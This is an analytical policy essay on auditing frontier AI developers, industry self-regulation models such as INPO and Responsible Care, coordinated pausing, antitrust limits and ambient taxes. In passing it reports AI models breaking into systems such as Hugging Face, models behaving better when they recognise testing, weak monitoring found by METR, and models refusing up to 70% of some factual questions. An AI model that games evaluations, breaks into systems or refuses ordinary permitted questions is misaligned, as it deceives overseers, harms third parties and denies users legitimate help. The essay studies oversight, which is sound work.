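The six signers could copy Gujarat's reform without waiting for a law. Each could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests. The small number of qualified auditors would make this harder. With six developers and three auditors, each auditor would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. Losing a client would hurt a large accounting firm much less. If all six developers used the same auditor, its audits would also miss the same kinds of problems at every company.

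### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is still the fullest proposal for a better system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, how it protects against theft and how it makes decisions about safety. They argue that testing a model on its own can mislead, because harm may come from a badly secured data centre or a manager who overrules the safety team.

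They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, which would require, for example, a reliable way to confirm that the records an auditor receives are complete.

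The levels would fix one of the accord's problems, since a company could no longer describe a two-week test of one model and a year-long investigation in the same words. They would also make the deterrence condition easier to meet. Nobody has measured detection rates, but if a level 1 audit caught deliberate cheating 10% of the time and a level 2 audit 40%, the penalty needed at level 2 would be a quarter of that at level 1.

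To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest that they disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other services.

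Their argument about who takes part is the most relevant to a danger spread over many firms. Audits cost money, so if only careful developers pay for them, those developers are at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to the developers with the weakest safeguards. But an auditor that works with many companies can compare their safeguards and notice when several share a fault, which a single company's own safety team can't do. However, the proposal covers only models that developers keep on their own computers, so it excludes most open-weight models.

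Some of the paper's 48 authors also have an interest in the result, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, and of the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. This is partly unavoidable, because the people who know most about auditing AI are those who do it. Their claim that the world needs many more auditors still deserves closer scrutiny than their account of what current audits miss.

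### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than most developers have, so its dealings with METR are a good test of what an auditor can achieve without legal powers. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In October, METR published a review of another section, on whether models might act against their developer's intentions when the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently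 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This distinction matters because the models are becoming more capable, and a company whose safety depends on their limits will lose that protection even if it changes nothing it does. The review also shows the value of confidential evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

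The review was fairly light, however, because Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning but couldn't check the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But a company with the right to block reviews can mislead the public even if it seldom uses that right. If five of ten reviews were critical and the company blocked four of those five, readers would see five favourable reviews and one critical one.

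The terms then improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six from METR company computers, desks, and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on the redacted material. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't reproduce its reasoning.

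### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

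Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and this seems right where power is concerned. A bank can't remove its supervisor over a bad report, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings and hope that others act on them.

Even so, METR's involvement has already led Anthropic to find a break-in it had missed. Anthropic's July search for break-ins by its models had overlooked one set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

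Anthropic found this incident before METR did because it had to prepare for an outside reviewer. The deterrence condition leaves out this benefit of auditing. A company that isn't trying to cheat may still learn something from getting its records in order. The auditor doesn't need legal powers for this to work, but the company must be willing to report what it finds.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control. This let one evaluator apply the same questions to four rivals over the same month. But participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

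### Time, access and what to check

Evaluators who test models before release complain that they can't do the work properly. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days instead of weeks. Several testers may have to share a single connection to the model, with limited use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, links these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side."

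Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require software flaws that nobody has published. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 50 of them could cost up to $5 million before anyone ran it. Canal sells evaluations, which gives him a reason to stress their cost, but hard tests are in short supply. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

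Unlike chemical plants, AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, but a model could learn to do it without anyone at the company intending it to. An auditor who sees only the finished model's answers may therefore be misled even if the developer is honest. Access to training records would help, since they might show when the behaviour began.

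Testing just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. This strengthens the case for permanent inspectors inside the company, who don't have to finish their work in the few days before a launch.

But inspectors also need something definite to inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready for them. Gujarat's auditors could compare a reading with a legal limit, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims about this that outsiders could disprove. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can debate it and develop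 better standards.

This objection is strongest for loss of control. Auditors can already check many simpler things, such as whether a test environment had a working internet connection, whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone read the warnings. Several of the failures of 2026 involved simple things like these. For the harder questions, the signers of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly and establish standards themselves, so the audited companies would decide what their auditors should look for.

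## Standards that an industry sets and polices itself

Competing companies in other industries have written and enforced their own safety standards, with very different results. American nuclear utilities built one of the most admired systems of self-regulation, while members of a chemical industry programme reduced their pollution no faster than companies outside it.

### When rivals police one another

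A company has reason to care about a rival's safety if an accident at one firm would hurt them all. Suppose one of ten firms is careless, with a 5% chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other nine 20 through stricter rules and lost public trust. The nine expect to lose 1 each, or 9 in total. If making the careless firm safe would cost 4, the other nine would gain by sharing the bill, although none would pay it alone.

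As in the free-riding example, the firms would still reject some safeguards that the public needs. Competition further weakens their incentive to prevent accidents, because customers may leave the firm that had the accident for its rivals. If the accident would cause each of the nine rivals to lose 20 but gain new business worth 15, their combined expected loss falls from 9 to 2.25, and the safeguard, which costs 4, is no longer worth it to them.

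Members must also be able to identify and penalize firms that fall behind. Otherwise a careless firm can benefit from the industry's good reputation without meeting its standards. Nash finds that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Frontier AI may now be in that position, but a shared bad reputation only gives companies a reason to start such a scheme and does not ensure that they will enforce it.

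### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), takes its title from the utilities' sense that one bad operator could ruin them all.

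The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for its 2011 report to learn whether oil companies could copy it. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on its report.

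INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15%, or seven to ten sites, got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference's guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

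The public never saw INPO's grades. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, publishes its grades but depends mostly on what companies choose to reveal. Secrecy probably made plant staff more candid with inspectors, who came from plants with similar troubles. But people living near a plant graded 4 didn't know its grade, and outsiders couldn't check whether INPO graded fairly.

A low grade also cost a plant money, because the utilities' shared insurer could see the grades and charged well-rated plants less. INPO met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, and alerted it to serious problems at particular plants. INPO seldom had to use the threat of NRC action. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) counted two occasions on which INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

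The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but little changed until its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, so the case is better evidence for combining peer pressure with regulation than for self-regulation.

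### How much credit the institute deserves

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Reactors ran at about 56% of capacity in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. Later improvements also had a commercial cause. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links a 10% rise in operating performance to the sale of almost half the country's reactors into competitive electricity markets and the mergers that followed.

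The system also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The damage had taken years to develop, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

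Frontier AI developers would find it hard to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the 1980s, most utilities had a regional monopoly, so they could help each other fix equipment without losing customers. INPO survived after many plants began to compete, which suggests that such a body can withstand competition. But utilities all sell the same electricity, whereas an AI developer that explains how it controls a model may also show its competitors how to build a better one.

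INPO's budget is easier to copy. The organization had about 400 employees and spent $99 million in 2010, just under $1 million per reactor. It matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, and matching salaries would matter even more in AI.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

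The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme, which had six codes covering more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually, for example, but didn't specify by how much. A company could meet that requirement by phasing out a toxic solvent or, at least formally, by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied it.

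King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the quantity of each that triggers an emergency response when it spills. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
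2. They estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release each year.
3. They scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that figure.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving more weight to larger ones, and tracked how the company changed from year to year.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up improvement.

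The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the pace of improvement increased among non-members but stayed about the same among members. A trade association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall as proof of success.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smokescreen for dirty companies, which looked much like clean ones once they joined and could point to their membership after an accident. They concede that members may have reported their releases more accurately than other companies, which would make members look dirtier. Their models also explain very little of the variation between companies.

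Later work supports the main finding. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, a fall of more than two-thirds. Members seem to have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut pollution because accidents make the news and damage every company's reputation, whereas few people notice a steady release of solvent.

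This suggests that AI developers might cooperate well to prevent another publicised break-in by their models, but less well to prevent harms that build up with little publicity.

#### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association had become the American Chemistry Council and had begun to add the missing checks. Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the council's response to the research that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Members later also needed an outside auditor to certify their management systems. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable, and contrasted them with other industries' voluntary measures.

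In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited a study he co-wrote with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That is a generous verdict from a co-author. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows the programme. But the auditor certifies how a company manages its pollution, and a plant with excellent procedures can still release more than its neighbours. King also finds that effective programmes tend to be backed by impartial evaluation and the threat of regulation or public campaigns, which fits INPO well.

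### DNA synthesis and the companies outside the club

A voluntary standard can also fail because some companies never join. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by post, and a malicious customer might try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, several manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check each order against a database of dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

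When a screening standard covers 80% of an industry, the companies outside it can undercut its members. If screening adds $3 to a $100 order, a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. A terrorist would choose that company even at a higher price, so 80% coverage may give much less than 80% of the protection. Members also have less reason to keep paying for checks that a dangerous customer can avoid.

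Screening is imperfect even where companies do it. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at MIT, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, including members of the consortium, and 36 shipped the fragments (*Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2024).

Large buyers can put pressure on non-members. In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screened their orders, which would have made screening profitable. A new administration ordered a revision of the policy in May 2025. Governments could put similar pressure on AI developers by buying only from those that meet a common standard. This would influence companies that want government contracts, but not those that give their models away.

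### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the same six members, a group that does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that all the forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The forum says this made members' models safer, but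 outsiders can't judge that claim because the exchanges are confidential.

Companies share information most readily when doing so also protects their income. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the forum to exchange information about rivals that copy their models by using the models' answers to train cheaper ones.

The forum doesn't inspect, grade or fine its members, and its sharing agreement is voluntary. After the Hugging Face breach, executives of other AI companies publicly pressed OpenAI for details, so private channels had evidently not given them enough.

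In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to INPO's peer inspections. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards turned off, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual tests, although they seldom made things up. Each company had designed its tests around its own models, so the scores weren't a fair ranking.

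Felstead points out that the exercise covered only models already on sale. A rival's inspectors could do more good by testing a model before release, but the developer would then have to show its next product to a competitor. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, could watch a reactor start up without learning anything that would help their employer win customers.

### A proposed standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a stronger standards body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that the leading companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and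 would certify outside auditors.

The model is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has none of these features so far. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

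| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Full-time inspectors and staff of other utilities | Each company checks itself | Nobody | Probably outside auditors |
| Who sees the results | All the chief executives, and the insurer | The trade association | No results to see | Undecided |
| Penalty for a laggard | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None | Undecided |
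| Regulator in the background | Yes, with power to close a plant | No role in the programme | None | None planned |

The proposed authority could end up like either INPO or Responsible Care, depending mainly on how the companies fill in the last column. If the authority starts without penalties, Responsible Care's record suggests that careless developers would have good reason to join, because membership would make them look careful.

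### Pausing together

The most ambitious proposal is for developers to stop work together when one of them discovers a serious danger. Under the scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause comparable work too. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

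The main attraction of shared standards is that a developer can admit to a dangerous result without falling behind. Pausing alone for three months would put it three months behind its rivals, but if they all pause, their order stays the same, so the developer has less reason to hide the result or explain it away.

But a company outside the scheme catches up whenever the members pause. If it starts four months behind, it will be one month behind after one three-month pause and ahead after a second. The scheme also gives members a shared interest in lenient tests, because one failed test pauses them all. Suppose a three-month delay costs each developer 10 units. With five members, a failed test costs the group 50, so all five may press the tester to pass a doubtful model. INPO's members had the opposite interest, because closing one bad plant cost the other utilities nothing.

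### Which agreements antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some as illegal whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

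Applying these rules to AI safety gives a rough ranking:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, jailbreaks or break-ins | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Test one another's released models | Low |
| Agree on a common set of safety tests | Moderate; a court would probably weigh benefits against harm |
| Exchange release dates or details of unreleased products | Higher, because it helps them to avoid competing |
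| Agree to delay models or limit what they can do | High, because it resembles restricting output |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety research | Very high, however good the cause |

The risk of a joint pause depends on who decides. Felstead assesses four versions that Alaga and Schuett propose:

| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
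| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them fails a test | Considerable risk; a court may condemn it automatically |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when told to | Still risky, but independent, objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | The government orders the pause | No violation |

The private pause with the least legal risk is also the weakest, because a developer that hasn't promised to pause can carry on. Only a law can bind every developer to a pause without legal risk. Antitrust law also limits how an industry can punish members that fall short of its standards, and King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

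### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

An example of this risk is the lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

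Antitrust plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave alike. Four executives might each call for slower progress because they share the same worry. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to make similar appeals, and both have now publicly called for structured constraints on the most advanced models (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*). Calling for a law is also much safer than arranging a private slowdown, because antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby the government together.

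Companies can still face charges over public statements, though. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, with using a call to investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A developer that announces "we will delay our next model if our competitors delay theirs" makes a somewhat similar offer, though for a very different purpose. Commitments that depend on what competitors do may therefore carry a legal risk that unconditional ones don't.

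Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year because better models came late, their losses would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the forum shares information about threats, both without a waiver. But without some legal protection, few company lawyers would approve an agreement to delay the next generation of models.

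Most of the antitrust specialists consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption might protect agreements that have little to do with safety, such as one between large developers to keep prices up. Guidance is quicker and easier to correct, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue over conduct that federal officials had approved.

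Congress could reduce that risk without exempting anyone. A law already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and standards bodies, and it limits damages to actual losses if those groups notify the government in advance. Explicitly extending this protection to joint safety testing would cut the award in the subscribers' example from $720 million to $240 million without weakening the ban on price-fixing.

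### Whether standards protect large firms

Another objection is that large companies may write standards that keep out small companies. Li reports this fear about the proposed authority, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in the rules. Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

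A standard can favour one way of doing business without mentioning it. If the authority required every developer to monitor how people use its models, a company that runs its models on its own computers could comply, but one that lets people download them could not. The rule might be justified, since open models are probably the most vulnerable to misuse, but the three companies writing it would also profit from it.

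Supporters can reply that standards for the most capable models would apply only to companies that can already afford enormous training costs, and that the authority could divide its costs fairly among them. INPO, for example, charges each utility according to the number of reactors it owns. If an AI authority needed $100 million a year and charged by revenue, a developer with 1% of the industry's sales would pay $1 million.

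Exempting small developers altogether would protect competition better, but malicious users could then turn to the exempt developers, just as they can order DNA from a synthesis company that doesn't screen its customers. A fairer system would apply the same safety requirements to every model above a given level of danger and give small developers free testing tools and votes on the rules. A government agency could also review each rule before it took effect, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA, and reject any that did more to exclude competitors than to reduce risk.

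## Making firms pay for the industry's total harm

An industry that writes its own standards may have little reason to enforce them. A government can give it a reason by making every firm pay for the harm the whole industry causes, even when nobody knows how much each firm contributed. Economists developed this idea for farm pollution, and lawmakers and judges have applied versions of it to nuclear power and medicines.

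Suppose rain washes fertiliser from twenty farms into a lake. A regulator can measure the fertiliser in the water but not how much came from each farm. As Segerson (1985) explains in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, the same farming methods can cause very different amounts of pollution depending on the weather, and watching every farmer would cost too much. The regulator therefore can't tax each farm on its own pollution, but it can charge every farm an ambient tax, which is based on the group's total harm to the lake.

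### Why splitting the bill fails

Dividing the cost of the damage among the firms gives each one too little reason to prevent it. Suppose five firms each release 20 units of a pollutant, and each unit does 10 of damage. The first unit a firm prevents costs it 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Each firm should prevent ten units, because preventing any more would cost society more than the damage avoided. But a firm that pays only a fifth of the damage saves 2 by preventing a unit, so it stops after two.

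If each firm instead pays for all the damage, preventing a unit saves it 10, and it prevents ten units. The drawback is that the state collects the cost of the damage five times over:

| What each firm pays | Units each prevents | Remaining damage | Total cost of prevention | Damage plus prevention | State collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A fifth of the damage | 2 | 900 | 10 | 910 | 900 |
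| All of the damage | 10 | 500 | 250 | 750 | 2,500 |

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem is general by considering a team whose members share what they produce but can't see how hard the others work. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. When everyone is working as hard as is best for the team, a member who works slightly less saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. If one of five members slacks off and output falls by 10, that member saves about 10 worth of effort, so only a pay cut of at least 10 would discourage it. But nobody knows who slacked off, so all five must lose 10. Total pay must therefore fall by 50 when output has fallen by only 10, which is impossible if the members always share exactly what they produce.

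Someone outside the team has to keep the other 40. Holmström saw this as a role for a firm's owner, and the state can fill that role for polluters.

Economists have looked for ways to collect less. Alpizar et al. (2004) describe a scheme that fines one suspect at random, guilty or not, and divides the money among the others. If the fine is 100 and there are five suspects, each has a one-in-five chance of losing 100 and a four-in-five chance of gaining 25. The average payment is zero, so this simple version deters only firms that dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that, for such firms, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one, works in more situations than any other scheme that keeps the money within the group. Both schemes would be hard to justify to an innocent firm that had to pay.

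A more attractive solution is to measure more outcomes. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that the payments can almost always balance if the regulator observes enough separate outcomes. There must be more outcomes than the total number of decisions the firms make, divided by one less than the number of firms. If five firms make one decision each, two measurements are enough (5/4 is less than 2). If they make three decisions each, the regulator needs four measurements. It might test the lake for several pollutants that farms release in different proportions.

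### The ambient tax

Segerson applied Holmström's reasoning to pollution in the 1985 paper and in a 1988 article with the same title. Let X be all firms' total emissions and D(X) the damage they cause, so that D′(X) is the damage from one more unit. Under the ambient tax, each firm pays D′(X) for every unit that any firm emits, so each extra unit it emits adds the full damage from that unit to its bill. Other firms' emissions also increase its bill but don't change its incentive, because it can't control them.

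The state can therefore refund most of the money without weakening the incentive. In the five-firm example, it could charge each firm 10 for every unit of total pollution above 50. The firms would then prevent ten units each, total pollution would be exactly 50, and no firm would pay. A firm that prevented only nine units would raise the total to 51 and owe 10.

Segerson's full scheme also pays every firm a subsidy when pollution is below the target. When pollution is above the target, it can charge a fixed fine, either on top of the tax or instead of it. Preventing ten units of pollution costs a firm 50 in total, so it would rather do that than pay a fine of more than 50, provided that the other four firms do their part. But if the others do nothing, the firm can't reach the target alone and will pay the fine anyway. It then has no reason to prevent anything, so all five firms may keep doing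 nothing.

The main advantage of the ambient tax is that the regulator only has to monitor the water, while farmers choose the cheapest way to keep it clean. Setting the right rate is harder because, as Segerson notes, the regulator must estimate the costs of prevention, the damage and each farm's effect on the lake. A stormy year could also leave careful farmers with a large bill.

The tax works only if each firm realises that it affects the industry's total harm. As Karp (1998) points out in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, this may be true of a few farms around a lake but not of millions of drivers in a city. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers, so it is more like the farms than the drivers.

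Karp also finds that if the tax rate rises when pollution is above the target and falls when it is below, firms may pay less than expected. In the example, lowering the rate by 1 would save a firm 50 under an ambient tax, but only 10 under a tax on its own ten units. The ambient tax therefore gives firms more reason to cut pollution now to bring the rate down later. If they are patient and the rate adjusts quickly, they may pay less in the long run than if the regulator could tax each firm on its own emissions.

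Florida has tried something similar with its Everglades Forever Act, under which a land tax rises if phosphorus pollution doesn't fall enough. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) cite it as a rare case of a law explicitly tying a tax rate to an environmental result.

### Laboratory tests

Most of the evidence on ambient taxes comes from experiments with paid volunteers. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four schemes on groups of six. Each player chose a number. A higher number earned the player more but raised the group's total, which determined everyone's tax, fine or bonus. Spraggon found that well-designed schemes could bring the group's total close to the target without costly monitoring or competition with other groups. An earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that groups would need one or the other to overcome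 free riding.

Players' choices varied a good deal, which the group totals don't show. In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon (2002) found that about two-thirds of players chose as if maximising their own earnings, while 28% seemed to have other aims and 6% chose at random. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments under Differing Information Conditions*, Spraggon tested whether it mattered how much players knew about one another's earnings. Those who knew less made less efficient choices, but the group totals didn't change significantly.

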